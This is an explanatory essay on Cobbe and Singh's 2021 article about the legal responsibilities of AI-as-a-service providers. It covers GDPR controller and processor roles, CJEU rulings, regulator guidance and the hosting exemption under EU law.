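# Cobbe and Singh on the Legal Responsibilities of AI-as-a-Service Providers

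## What AI as a service is and what the article asks

*Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021), by legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and computer scientist Jatinder Singh, is a legal article about companies that run AI models on their own servers and charge other organisations to use them on demand through the cloud. This is called AI as a service, or AIaaS. The company that runs the model is the provider, and the organisation that builds it into an application is the customer. Cobbe and Singh ask who is responsible under EU law for the personal data that passes through such a service, and whether the provider has any protection from liability when a customer uses the service illegally. They conclude that providers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing, and that providers have no protection from liability for customers' illegal activity.

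Those conclusions depend on a few legal terms. In EU data protection law, a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and two or more parties who decide this together for the same processing are joint controllers. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions, and has far fewer duties. The hosting exemption protects a service that stores its users' information from liability for illegal content or activity it does not know of. In 2021 this exemption was in Article 14 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive. A provider outside the exemption loses that defence, but is liable only if someone shows that it broke a rule.

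Cobbe and Singh qualified their conclusion about joint control, tying it to "current practice" and saying that it arises "often" and for "aspects" of the processing, but they stated the lack of protection without qualification. A year earlier, in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, including Cobbe and Singh, had called it uncertain whether the exemption covered AIaaS. Cobbe and Singh also concluded more broadly in 2021 that traditional ideas of who plays which legal role fit these arrangements badly, because the provider influences what the customer's application does and the two are so unequal in power.

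The article analyses EU law as it stood and ends with some issues for future regulation. It does not draft a statute or study catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It was published in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review* in May 2021, before the EU adopted its AI Act and before language models became a mass product.

Cobbe is now Associate Professor in Law and Technology at the University of Cambridge, with a doctorate on machine learning in commercial and state internet surveillance. Singh, according to his University of Cambridge profile, holds chairs at Cambridge and at a German research centre for trustworthy data science, and leads the Compliant & Accountable Systems group, where Cobbe worked before moving to the law faculty. Microsoft, a large AIaaS provider, has partly funded the group's research. The 2020 paper acknowledges this funding, as do two later papers that extend the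 2021 argument: Cobbe, Veale and Singh's *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) and *Out of Context* (2023), by Lewicki, Lee and colleagues. An older University of Cambridge profile also lists Cobbe as a member of the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, through which the funding came. The funding is no obvious reason to discount the conclusions, since they run against a provider's interests.

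### From the camera to the invoice

Suppose a shop wants to know when someone it has barred returns. It puts a camera over the door and opens an account with a cloud face-analysis service. On the provider's website, the shop chooses the functions it wants and uploads photographs of the people it has barred. After that, everything runs through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that one program uses to send requests to another.

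When a visitor comes in, the shop's software sends a still image to the provider's interface with an instruction to look for a match. The provider's system checks that the account is genuine and has permission to make the request, runs its model on the image and returns a result, such as a probable match with the fourth photograph. Javadi and colleagues describe the same sequence for AIaaS in general. The shop then decides how to respond. A guard may turn the visitor away, or the shop may pass the alert to a security firm.

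The provider charges by use. Javadi and colleagues compared the image services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found that all three charged in much the same way, per call or per image. A customer who wanted two kinds of analysis on one image paid for both. Amazon also charged for each set of facial measurements a customer stored.

The provider in this example also keeps some of the shop's images and uses them to improve its model. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the largest providers can test and refine their models in this way on the data that customers send in, which moves part of the cost of development into a process that the customers pay for. The visitor has no contract with the provider and has probably never heard of it.

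Cobbe and Singh call the whole sequence, from the camera through the provider's model to the guard at the door, a processing chain. Even in this short chain, two companies have made decisions about the same picture. The shop decided to watch its door and look for certain people, while the provider decided how its model tells faces apart and which images to keep. Real chains are often longer. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system in which one service detects a face and triggers a second to identify the person, which then triggers a third to record the sighting and raise an alert. The route can differ each time because the result at one step determines where the data goes next.

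### Kinds of service

The shop bought a ready-made model. Other customers want a model trained on their own data, or want to hand over the whole task. Lewicki and colleagues reviewed providers' websites and marketing, then sorted the services by how much control the customer keeps.

Customers have the most control on model-building platforms. They supply a dataset, choose what the model should predict and limit the training time, and the platform does nearly everything else. With AI interfaces, the kind of service the shop uses, the provider has already trained the model for a common task in vision, speech, text or data analysis, and the customer has little or no say in how it works. Fully managed services handle a whole task, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans, often through their own user interface, so the customer needs no programmer. These categories overlap. Amazon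 and Google, for instance, have sold ready-made vision models that customers can partly retrain.

Today's language-model interfaces belong in the middle group. Lewicki and colleagues excluded large language models and generative tools from their survey, though they allowed that some of their points might carry over. Cobbe and colleagues, writing in the same year, counted models that generate text, images, audio or video as AI services, and gave the example of copywriting software built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Including them seems the better choice, because a company that builds a help desk on a language model sends text to the provider's interface, receives a computed reply and pays by use, just as the shop does with its pictures. A face service does a handful of things, but a language model will attempt almost any task a customer can put into words, so its provider can foresee even less of what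 customers will do with it.

Some familiar uses of AI fall outside the definition. Someone who uses a chatbot on the provider's own website deals with the provider directly, with no customer in between. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines has no provider in this sense, and Lewicki and colleagues exclude such tools.

### Why the authors see power here

Cobbe and Singh start from the claim that providers hold significant power because so many applications will come to depend on them. According to the 2023 papers, few organisations have the expertise, computing power and large amounts of suitable data needed to build an advanced model, so most rent one. Smaller customers rent on standard-form contracts that they cannot negotiate, and providers typically reserve the right to change or withdraw the service. Providers make few or no checks on who a customer is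 or what it intends. The shop's system stops working if the provider drops its face service, whereas the provider loses only one small account if the shop leaves.

Renting a model also differs from renting disk space. A business that keeps its files in the cloud still writes, or at least chooses, the software that processes them, whereas an AIaaS provider supplies the processing itself. Lewicki and colleagues make this point about providers in general, and their tests illustrate how it can affect customers. They ran photographs from a public dataset through the age-estimation services of Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese providers Baidu and Face++. Amazon's estimates were off by about five or six years on average for people under 60, and by between 16 and 20 years for people over 60, depending on the racial group. The services may well have improved since, but any customer who built on Amazon's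 service at the time inherited that error and could not correct the model.

The strength of the argument depends on how many serious rivals the provider has and how easily the shop can switch to one. An off-the-shelf interface is easy to plug in and may also be easy to replace with a rival's. Cobbe and colleagues accept that some participants in a chain are easier to replace than others. If the shop can move to a competitor in an afternoon, a contract it cannot negotiate is much less of a burden.

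Measured by the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the cloud infrastructure market is about as concentrated as it was when the article appeared. Synergy Research Group, in *Amazon, Microsoft & Google Grab the Big Numbers* (2021), put their shares of world spending at 33%, 20% and 10% for the third quarter of 2021. For the same quarter of 2026, Haranas, in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), reported Synergy figures of 26%, 19% and 16%. The combined share barely moved, from 63% to 61%, while quarterly spending rose from about $45 billion to $168 billion. These figures don't show the increasing consolidation that Cobbe and colleagues described in 2023.

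Newcomers include SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI and now has 3%, and Anthropic, which has 2%. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues described OpenAI as running entirely on Microsoft's cloud, but Synergy now counts it among the twenty largest cloud providers. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary servers and storage, so they are only a rough guide to AIaaS.

The difficulty of switching providers is harder to measure. In *Platform power in AI* (2024), Luitse used archived product pages, company blogs and press releases from 2017 to 2021 to study how Amazon, Microsoft and Google built up their AI services. The study found that the companies tied together their own hardware, development tools and finished models, drew outside developers in one sector after another into building on them, and hid the workings behind simple interfaces. Each of these practices makes a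 provider's services easier to start using and harder to leave. But most of the evidence is what the companies published about themselves, so it shows what their strategy was more reliably than how well it worked.

The European Commission came to a similar view in June 2026, in a preliminary finding that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. This EU law places extra duties on platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, as The News International noted in *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Commission's reasons included lock-in, high switching costs and the current importance of AI tools when companies choose a cloud, according to a June 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. The two companies had the right to contest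 the finding.

Market dominance is a matter of competition law and does not by itself make a provider a data controller. A controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed, so a very large provider can still be a processor acting on a small client's instructions. Market power affects the legal question more narrowly. A processor must act on its controller's instructions, but a shop is poorly placed to give any if it cannot negotiate the contract, inspect the model or find out which of its images the provider has kept.

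## Who is responsible for the personal data

Cobbe and colleagues note that providers typically describe themselves in their service agreements as processors, which leaves the customer, even a small shop, as the controller. Cobbe and Singh think this is often wrong. Their reasoning, reconstructed here with the help of how they cite the article in later work, is that whether a company is a controller depends on what it does with the data at each stage of processing, rather than on what its contract says. On this reconstruction, the provider helps decide why and how to process the data at some stages, and is often a joint controller with its customer for those stages.

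The EU's highest court has largely settled the points about facts and stages. Lawyers and regulators still disagree about how much the provider decides.

### What each role involves

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a controller has most of the duties. It needs a lawful ground for processing personal data, such as consent. It must also tell people what it does with their data, answer their requests to see or delete it, keep it secure and be able to show that it complies.

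A processor has lighter duties than a controller. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, sets them out in *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), a report on who is responsible when a supplier adapts an AI model. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, secure the data, and help the controller with people's requests, security incidents and risk assessments. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that a processor also needs the controller's consent before it subcontracts, and remains liable to the controller for a subcontractor's failures. A small AI company that acts as a processor therefore needs its customers' permission to run its model on Amazon's servers.

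Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree which of them will do what, and to make the essence of the agreement available to the people concerned. Whatever they agree, a person can take a request to either of them. Each controller also needs its own legal ground. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) points out that joint controllers who rely on a legitimate interest must each have one of their own.

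Article 82 deals with compensation. Suppose the face service wrongly matches a visitor, a guard turns the visitor away, and a court finds that the matching broke the GDPR. If the shop and the provider were joint controllers of the matching, the visitor could claim the full loss from either, and whichever paid could recover the other's share. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. If the provider was a processor, it would be liable only if it had broken a duty the GDPR places on processors or had acted outside the shop's lawful instructions.

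### Three rulings on shared control

The leading cases interpret a 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition of a controller has stayed essentially the same. A German training company, Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, ran a Facebook page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company free, anonymous statistics about the visitors, on terms the company could not negotiate. In 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors what the cookies did. The company replied that it had not commissioned the processing and could not influence it.

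The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against the company, according to the court's press release *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018). The company had helped determine the purposes and means of the processing by choosing what kinds of visitor it wanted statistics about. Using someone else's platform did not release it from its obligations.

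A month later, in *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the court considered Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland who took notes on the people they visited. The members chose what to write down, but their religious community organised the preaching and allocated areas to them, and the notes helped it spread the faith. The court held that this could make the community a joint controller, even if it had never seen the notes or issued written instructions about them.

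The most important ruling for AIaaS is *Fashion ID GmbH & Co. KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV* (2019). An online clothing shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When anyone opened the page, their browser sent data to Facebook, even if they had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. The court held that the shop could be a joint controller for collecting and transmitting this data, since none of it would have reached Facebook without the button and both companies gained commercially. But the shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, and the court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible.

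These rulings support the claim that control depends on the facts and varies from stage to stage, but they are less helpful on whether providers are controllers. In the two Facebook cases, the disputed party was a smaller business that used a large company's system, much like an AIaaS customer. Facebook was plainly a controller because it used the data for its own ends, whereas a provider that returns a result and deletes the picture does not.

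The Jehovah's Witnesses case is a closer parallel, since the court held the organisation responsible as well as the people who handled the data. But the community wanted its members to make the visits they took notes for, whereas a face-analysis provider has no interest in whether the shop keeps a particular person out. The court has since gone further with platforms. In its 2025 Russmedia ruling, it treated an online marketplace as a controller of personal data in a user's advertisement.

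### The shop's picture, stage by stage

The shop decides to put up a camera, chooses whose photographs to upload and sends the stills, so it is the controller for collecting the images. The provider would normally have no part in that decision. If the provider keeps some of the pictures for its own use, however, the shop is handing over its visitors' faces for the provider's purposes as well as its own, and one could argue from *Fashion ID* that the two are joint controllers for transmitting those pictures. The parallel is imperfect because Facebook received the data in exchange for the publicity the button brought, while this shop pays in money and would send the pictures anyway. This argument for joint control does not apply if the provider uses the pictures only to provide the service.

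Next, the provider's model compares the still with the photographs of barred people. Because the shop has set the purpose, the usual view is that the shop is the controller and the provider is its processor. That changes if the provider starts to make a controller's decisions, for example by estimating every visitor's age and sex without the shop's asking, or by deciding how long to store the facial measurements. The main dispute is whether designing and training the model is also enough to make the provider a joint controller.

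The provider's role is easier to determine when it keeps images to improve the model. It decides to keep them, selects them and uses the results across its business, so it is a controller for this stage. It is probably a separate controller rather than a joint one, since the shop has no say in how the provider trains its models. Cobbe and colleagues accept that parties whose interests diverge may be separate controllers. The visitor is still protected, because a separate controller has all the duties of a controller, including finding a lawful ground for keeping the image.

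If the shop instead asked the provider to train a version of the model on the shop's pictures for the shop's use alone, the provider would normally be a processor. If the two companies planned a new product together and jointly chose the data for it, they would be joint controllers.

Finally, the guard acts on the alert. The shop alone decides what happens after a match, so it is the sole controller for that decision, however much the model's accuracy affects it. A provider that pooled its customers' photographs into a common list of barred people would be in a different position, because it would help decide whom the shops looked for.

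### Does designing the model amount to control?

The provider's best defence comes from *Guidelines 07/2020* (2021) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The guidelines separate essential from non-essential means of processing. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) summarised the draft, only a controller may decide the essential means: which data to process, about whom, for how long and who has access. A processor may choose practical matters such as hardware, software and security measures. On this reading, the provider remains a processor because it chooses the software and leaves the choice of faces to the shop.

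A processor may also sell a ready-made service, but the customer must actively approve how the processing works and be able to request changes, according to another law firm's summary, Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB publishes guidelines on the concepts of controller and processor*. The processor cannot later alter essential elements of the processing without the customer's approval. AIaaS providers typically reserve the right to change their services. Using that right to collect more data or keep it longer is hard to reconcile with the guidelines. It is less clear whether switching to a more accurate model would alter an essential element.

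Data protection authorities disagree about which means of processing are essential. The French authority, CNIL, includes hardware and software in its guidance on developing AI systems. If that is right, a provider's choice of model counts towards making it a controller.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has made the fullest case for joint control. It published *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* in August 2024, in response to a government review that recommended it issue guidance on AIaaS. The ICO's view does not bind EU authorities because the UK has left the EU, but British law still uses the same roles as EU law.

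The ICO argued that a developer partly determines how customers will later process data when it chooses the training data, architecture and safety measures. A customer of a "closed-access" model, which it can use but not inspect or rebuild, often lacks the information or expertise to understand or change those choices. The ICO concluded that joint control was likely in such cases.

The ICO worked through an example in which company A builds a model, adapts it with company B's customer data and runs it for B on A's own cloud. A is the sole controller for gathering the original training data and building the base model. For adapting and running the model, the ICO said A is a processor if B has meaningful influence over the main decisions, or a joint controller with B if they determine the purposes and means together, even if B has much less influence than A.

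This argument is stronger on the means of processing than on its purposes. The customer may not control how the model works, but a controller also decides why to process the data, and the provider has no view on whether the shop should watch its door or count its queue. A payroll company also fixes its methods in advance and runs them on its own servers, and that alone would hardly make it a joint controller of its clients' wage records. The best reply is that a payroll client can check the arithmetic, while a shop cannot know which training pictures made a face model less accurate for some of its visitors. That is a good reason to give the provider duties of its own, but it is less clear that it makes the provider a joint controller under the present definition.

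The ICO received 16 responses, seven through its survey form and nine by email. Five of the seven organisations that used the form agreed with its analysis. Generative AI developers accepted that they were controllers while building their models, but not once customers were using them. The prevailing view in the technology sector was that developers were then processors. The ICO kept its position, saying that joint control was more likely where both parties "retain shared objectives or influence" when the model is in use.

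*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on human oversight, comes to the opposite conclusion. It argues that companies which only supply an AI system have no influence over the particular data their customers process with it, so there is no joint control without a specific contractual arrangement. This is persuasive for software that customers install on their own machines, but less so for AIaaS, where the provider itself receives and processes each picture. And if the facts decide who is a controller, joint control can't depend on a contract, because a provider with real influence has it whether or not a clause says so.

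For an ordinary request, where the provider returns a result and keeps nothing, the provider therefore seems better classed as a processor under current EU law. The ICO's argument is stronger the more the provider decides what the service does with each customer's data.

### The claim to be only a processor

Some respondents to the ICO argued that a developer could remain a processor even when it used customers' data to improve its own models, because the customers would benefit too. The ICO rejected this argument, saying that a developer that processes data for its own purposes is a controller for that processing. In the ICO's example, if A is B's processor, A may not use what people type into B's service for further training unless B agrees to share the data with A, which then acts as a separate controller.

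Cobbe and colleagues had made much the same complaint in 2023, but their paper seems to contradict the 2021 article. In the article's abstract, Cobbe and Singh describe providers as often joint controllers. In the later paper, Cobbe and colleagues write that "under current understandings" customers are likely controllers and providers may be processors, and they cite the article in support. The two descriptions differ partly because the abstract is about "aspects" of the processing, while the later passage is about how the relationship as a whole is usually classified.

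The later paper also criticises the usual view. The law treats a processor as the subordinate party, but an AIaaS provider is usually the more powerful one, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the legal labels misdescribe who holds power.

The wording Cobbe and colleagues use still differs somewhat from that of 2021. When they discuss the reuse of customer data, they call the provider "the controller" for that processing, which suggests sole rather than joint control. This fits the shop example better.

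A false label in a contract has no legal force, but it can still be effective in practice unless someone challenges it. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a challenge means going to court or persuading a regulator to investigate. The barred visitor is unlikely to do either over one photograph.

### Sweden's answer on fine-tuning

IMY's report of June 2026 came out of a three-month pilot with Eggsplain, a Swedish company that supplies servers and an app store of AI applications built on other companies' models. The report deals mainly with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on narrower data. Under the report, responsibility depends on whose purpose the training serves. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on its own initiative, for a product it will sell widely, is normally the controller, while one that does so on a particular customer's instructions is normally a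 processor, even if it chooses the tools and some technical settings. The supplier and customer are joint controllers when they decide together on the purpose and the essential means. A supplier that merely passes on an application and never handles the personal data in it is normally neither a controller nor a processor.

IMY took a more conventional view than the ICO of a model in use. It starts from the position that the customer is the controller and that a supplier running the technical environment may be a processor. Drawing on the EDPB's guidelines, it added that a shared commercial interest is normally not enough for joint control, so charging a fee for each picture would not normally be enough to make a provider a joint controller. This can be consistent with *Fashion ID*, because the website in that case had decisive influence over the collection as well as something to gain from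 it.

The two regulators differ partly because they considered different settings. Eggsplain's applications run in a server environment the customer chose, sometimes on the customer's own hardware, whereas the ICO was thinking of closed models on the developer's cloud. But IMY's general statements also cover cloud services, so the two do disagree to some extent.

The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch found no surprises in the Swedish report and doubted whether anyone could draw such precise distinctions in practice. A supplier might adapt a model for one customer and then find it useful for others. IMY would assess the later use separately, which is sound in principle but depends on someone noticing when that use begins. The law firm Fylgia, in *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), concluded that a standard agreement naming the provider as processor for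 everything may not be enough, and advised customers to look closely at any clause that lets a provider train or improve its models on their data.

### Agreeing who does what

Joint controllers have to divide their duties by agreement, which is awkward when one of them writes all the contracts. One industry body told the ICO that a dominant party might push its obligations onto the other, and that joint control could slow replies to people who ask for their data. A technology company said joint control only created confusion and that clear contracts would work better.

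If the provider is still labelled a processor, the problem of unequal bargaining power remains. According to Elvinger Hoss' *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, a law firm's note on the draft guidelines, a controller cannot excuse unlawful terms on the grounds that its processor had more bargaining power. The small shop is thus responsible for a contract it had no chance to change. Under joint control, the provider would at least owe duties directly to the visitor, who could take a request to either company however they had divided the work.

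Article 26 also does not require the parties to negotiate each term. A provider could publish a standard division of duties along with its other terms. The provider might agree to explain how the model works and to delete stored measurements on request, while the shop puts up a sign by the camera and deals with complaints about the guard. The ICO stressed that such an arrangement does not have to make both parties responsible for everything.

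Joint control is harder to apply to longer chains of services. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that it can work where the companies involved have no direct relationship or do not know of each other. The shop has a contract with its provider, but if the provider passes the picture to a second service, which uses a third, the shop may not know there is anyone else to make an agreement with.

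## Whether providers are protected when customers break the law

A customer can break many laws besides the GDPR. It might use a facial analysis service to keep out people of one ethnic group, or a language model to write false accusations about a rival. If the customer is hard to find or has no money, the person harmed may prefer to sue the provider. Since 2000, EU law has protected some internet companies from claims over what their users do. Cobbe and Singh concluded that this protection does not cover AIaaS providers.

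### The three exemptions

The European Union's E-Commerce Directive exempted companies from liability for other people's information that they transmitted, cached or hosted. Article 12 covered transmission, such as carrying emails across a network, provided the company did not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the contents. Article 13 covered caching, which means keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery, provided the company did not alter the information. Article 14 covered hosting, which means storing information at a user's request.

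A host was protected only while it had no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information. It also had to be unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent if the claim was for damages. Once it knew, it could keep its protection by acting quickly to remove the material or block access to it. The exemption did not apply if the user acted under the host's authority or control, and a court could still order an exempt host to stop an infringement. Article 15 barred member states from imposing a general duty to monitor on companies carrying out any of the three activities.

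The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) now contains these rules. Article 4 covers transmission, Article 5 caching, Article 6 hosting, and Article 8 the ban on general monitoring duties. Article 7, on companies that voluntarily look for illegal content, is new.

### Why running a model is not hosting

The shop's face service does not fit the exemptions for transmission or caching, because the shop sends a photograph and gets back something else, a probable match. The remaining exemption is for hosting. Javadi and colleagues doubted that it applies, because a provider's models classify, predict and make decisions, which is more than passive storage. Cobbe and Singh reached a firmer conclusion in 2021, probably for similar reasons. If so, their argument would be that the exemption protects a neutral host that stores users' information, whereas an AIaaS provider uses its own model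 to compute a new result.

The neutrality requirement comes from the directive's preamble, which limits the exemptions to activity of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature", and from two CJEU rulings that Javadi and colleagues cite. In Google France (2010), brand owners objected that Google sold their trade marks as search keywords to other advertisers. The court held that Google could be a host of the advertisements unless it had played an active role that gave it knowledge of or control over them. Charging for the service did not make Google's role active, but helping to write an advertisement might. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), which concerned sales that infringed L'Oréal's trade marks, the court held that a marketplace loses the exemption for offers it has helped to present or promote.

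The main difference from AIaaS is that in both cases users had supplied the disputed material. Even if an AIaaS provider ran its model in the same way for every customer and took no interest in the outcome, the match would still be information that its own system produced. According to the preamble of the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the provider of the service rather than its user. The argument that the provider creates something new is therefore stronger than the argument that it is not neutral.

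The exemption also protects a host only from liability for information. The Act defines illegal content broadly, including information that is illegal because of the activity it relates to, so photographs that a shop uploads for a discriminatory watchlist might count. But the guard's refusal to let the visitor in causes the harm, and that refusal is not stored information.

### What the provider does store

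An AIaaS provider stores some things for its customers. The shop uploads photographs of the people it has barred, and a company that wants its own version of a language model uploads training examples. The Act's preamble lists cloud computing and file storage as examples of hosting. Under the preamble, hosting can also be one part of a larger service, and the classification depends, case by case, on what the service technically does.

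A provider has a good claim to the exemption when it only stores an illegal file that a customer uploaded. If the provider copies a customer's images to train its own model, it is no longer storing them at the customer's request, and the exemption would probably not cover the copies. Cobbe and Singh's statement that providers have no protection is too broad if they meant it to include stored files, but it is more defensible for what the model does with those files.

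Providers could also argue that computation can be neutral. The preamble describes a neutral service as one limited to "merely technical and automatic processing" of what the user supplies. A face model processes every photograph automatically, using the same method for every customer, and no employee has to look at it. In Google France, Google's software processed the advertisements and decided their order, and the court did not think this was enough to rule out the exemption.

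### How the case law has moved since 2021

In June 2021, a month after the article appeared, the CJEU decided YouTube and Cyando, a case that Javadi and colleagues had thought might clarify the law. Rights holders had sued YouTube and Cyando, a file-hosting company, over music and books that users had uploaded without permission. The court held that both companies could use the exemption as long as they did not play an active role that gave them knowledge of the content or control over it. YouTube's automatic indexing, search function and recommendations did not show that it knew of particular illegal videos. The preamble of the Digital Services Act repeats this point, and the ruling was encouraging for companies that rely on automation.

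The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling of 16 June 2026 is much less encouraging for providers. It joined two French disputes, one of which concerned Coyote System, whose driving app passes drivers' reports of roadside police checks to other drivers. A French decree allowed the authorities to forbid this for a limited time in a limited area. According to the court's press release, *Information society services* (2026), a company that uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order to pass on its users' information controls that information, and so cannot claim the hosting exemption.

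A provider can lose protection through either knowledge or control, as ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) explains. A company that controls the information loses the exemption even if nobody there sees it because the process is automated. This weakens the argument that automated computation is neutral, since setting an algorithm's rules in advance can now amount to control.

Neither ruling concerned AIaaS, and the comparison with Coyote is imperfect. Coyote's system decided which users' messages reached other people, whereas the face service returns a result to the shop that asked for it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's note *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) stresses two limits on the Coyote ruling. First, the ruling applies to algorithms that work in the interest of the operator or its service, and the shop's provider could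 argue that it matches faces in the shop's interest. Second, the court left room for algorithms that merely categorise or index information to make it easier to find. A service that labels a customer's stored photographs so that staff can search them might qualify, but comparing visitors with a watchlist goes well beyond categorising or indexing.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. Church (2026), in *EU – The end of the hosting defence as we know it*, wrote that the court had largely removed the defence, while Osborne Clarke warned against overstating the implications. They also disagree about whether the ruling applies to the Digital Services Act, since the court was interpreting the older directive. Church saw no obvious reason for a different outcome, because the Act's preamble also denies the exemption to a company whose active role gives it "knowledge of, or control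 over" the information. Osborne Clarke cited a 2025 case about the online retailer Zalando, in which the EU's General Court refused to use the directive's concept of an intermediary when applying the Act. Church's view of the Act seems more likely to prevail, since its drafters said they wanted to preserve the old framework and repeated that framework's central test.

### Being unprotected is not the same as being liable

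Losing the hosting exemption matters only if someone has a claim against the provider, which under the Act's preamble depends on other EU or national law. Church gives the example of a defamatory post. Without the exemption, a platform's liability is likely to depend on questions such as whether local law treats it as a publisher. Similarly, if a customer published a false accusation written by a provider's language model, the claimant would have to show that the provider had published it or broken some other rule, and the outcome could vary between member states.

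If the shop runs its face recognition without any lawful ground under the GDPR, the hosting exemption is irrelevant, even if the provider is a host. The E-Commerce Directive excluded questions covered by EU data protection law from the start, and the CJEU applied the same principle in its Russmedia ruling of December 2025.

In that case, someone used Russmedia's online marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed the advertisement when it learned of it, but the contents had already spread elsewhere online, according to the *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) of the German law firm Loschelder. The court treated Russmedia as a controller jointly with the advertiser. It also held, in Church's summary, that the hosting defence does not apply to liability under the GDPR.

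A visitor's GDPR claim against the face-service provider therefore depends on whether the provider is a controller or a processor, regardless of whether it qualifies for hosting protection. This makes Cobbe and Singh's conclusions about joint control and hosting more independent than they first appear. The first matters most for personal data, and the second matters for defamation, copyright, discrimination and other areas of law.

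If the shop used the service to keep out an ethnic group, for example, a visitor might also have a claim under discrimination law. The visitor could succeed against the provider as well as the shop only if a rule made suppliers liable for their customers' discrimination. Such a rule might well depend on what the supplier knew.

### The incentive not to look

If a company can lose its protection because of what it knows, it has a reason to avoid finding out what its customers do. Javadi and colleagues argued that an AIaaS provider which might qualify as a host could prefer to "play dumb", because monitoring its customers might make its role active and would oblige it to act on any illegality it found.

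Article 7 of the Digital Services Act removes part of this incentive. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* traces the article to the CJEU's distinction between active and neutral hosts, which had left companies unsure whether they could investigate voluntarily without losing protection. A company can now look for illegal content without losing its exemption, provided it does so diligently and in good faith and meets the other conditions. But if an investigation gives it actual knowledge of something illegal, it must act quickly or it can still lose the exemption. Knowing generally that some users store illegal material does not trigger that duty, so a company that never looks may never have to act.

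A July 2026 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union complicates the question of whether providers are protected. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted online gambling. Google shared advertising revenue with the videos' creator, and before agreeing to do so it had reviewed the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos and their descriptions. According to the court's press release, *Multimedia platforms* (2026), this review gave Google specific knowledge of the essential content, so Google could not claim to be a neutral intermediary. The Italian court still has to check the facts.

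Under the judgment, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026) on a German law firm's website, a platform does not lose the exemption just because it comes across an illegal video by chance, hears of one from an outsider or uses software to detect them. Google's review was different because it served a commercial agreement and went beyond the standard checks on every upload. It made no difference whether people or software carried it out. The law firm RPC concluded in *The hosting defence* that a platform effectively knows what such a review team knows.

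Some AIaaS providers vet a customer's plans before granting access. A provider that also inspected a large customer's files before signing a special contract would be in much the same position as Google. A provider that scanned every upload for illegal images would be safer. The ruling could therefore discourage providers from inspecting a customer's files closely, even though this is more likely than scanning to reveal what the customer intends.

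But this incentive exists only where the provider has an exemption to lose. If Cobbe and Singh are right, it has none for running its model, so hosting law gives it no reason to stay ignorant of how customers use the model. Their 2021 conclusion would thus remove much of the problem described in the 2020 paper. Ignorance could still help a provider avoid liability for the files it stores, or under any national rule that makes liability depend on what a supplier knew.

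A provider outside the exemption also loses the protection of the ban on general monitoring duties. ACA-Europe reports that in the Coyote case, the CJEU held that the ban does not apply to a company that controls its users' information. If running a model is not hosting, the ban would not stop a member state from requiring AIaaS providers to monitor how customers use their models.

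## What duties providers should bear

Cobbe and colleagues argue that each company in a supply chain should be accountable for the parts it controls, but not for the whole chain. Some companies supply only supporting services that barely affect the outcome. In the shop example, the provider would answer for how well its model matches faces, and the shop would answer for whom it puts on its list and what the guard does after a match.

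The principle is harder to apply to misuse. The provider doesn't choose the shop's purpose, so arguably it isn't responsible for a discriminatory list. But it controls access to the model and can refuse or close the shop's account. The main disagreement is over how far that power should oblige the provider to find out what its customers are doing.

### What each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a chain beyond which a company cannot see who is involved or what they do. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further away. The face-service provider sees the shop's account and its pictures, but may not know whether the camera is over a shop door or outside a union office. The shop knows where its camera is, but cannot inspect the training data or change the model, and may not notice when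 the provider updates it.

Visitors know the least about who receives their personal data. Cobbe and colleagues cite a CJEU ruling that people have a right to learn who the recipients are, but a controller that doesn't know the recipients' names can give only general categories.

The horizon also makes risks hard to assess, because a proper assessment requires knowledge of both the model and its use. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no company knows enough about both, so laws built on risk management may not suit these chains. Lewicki and colleagues, who include Cobbe and Singh, seem to disagree in a paper from the same year. They want risk-management processes for all AI services, whereas the draft AI Act required them only for high-risk systems.

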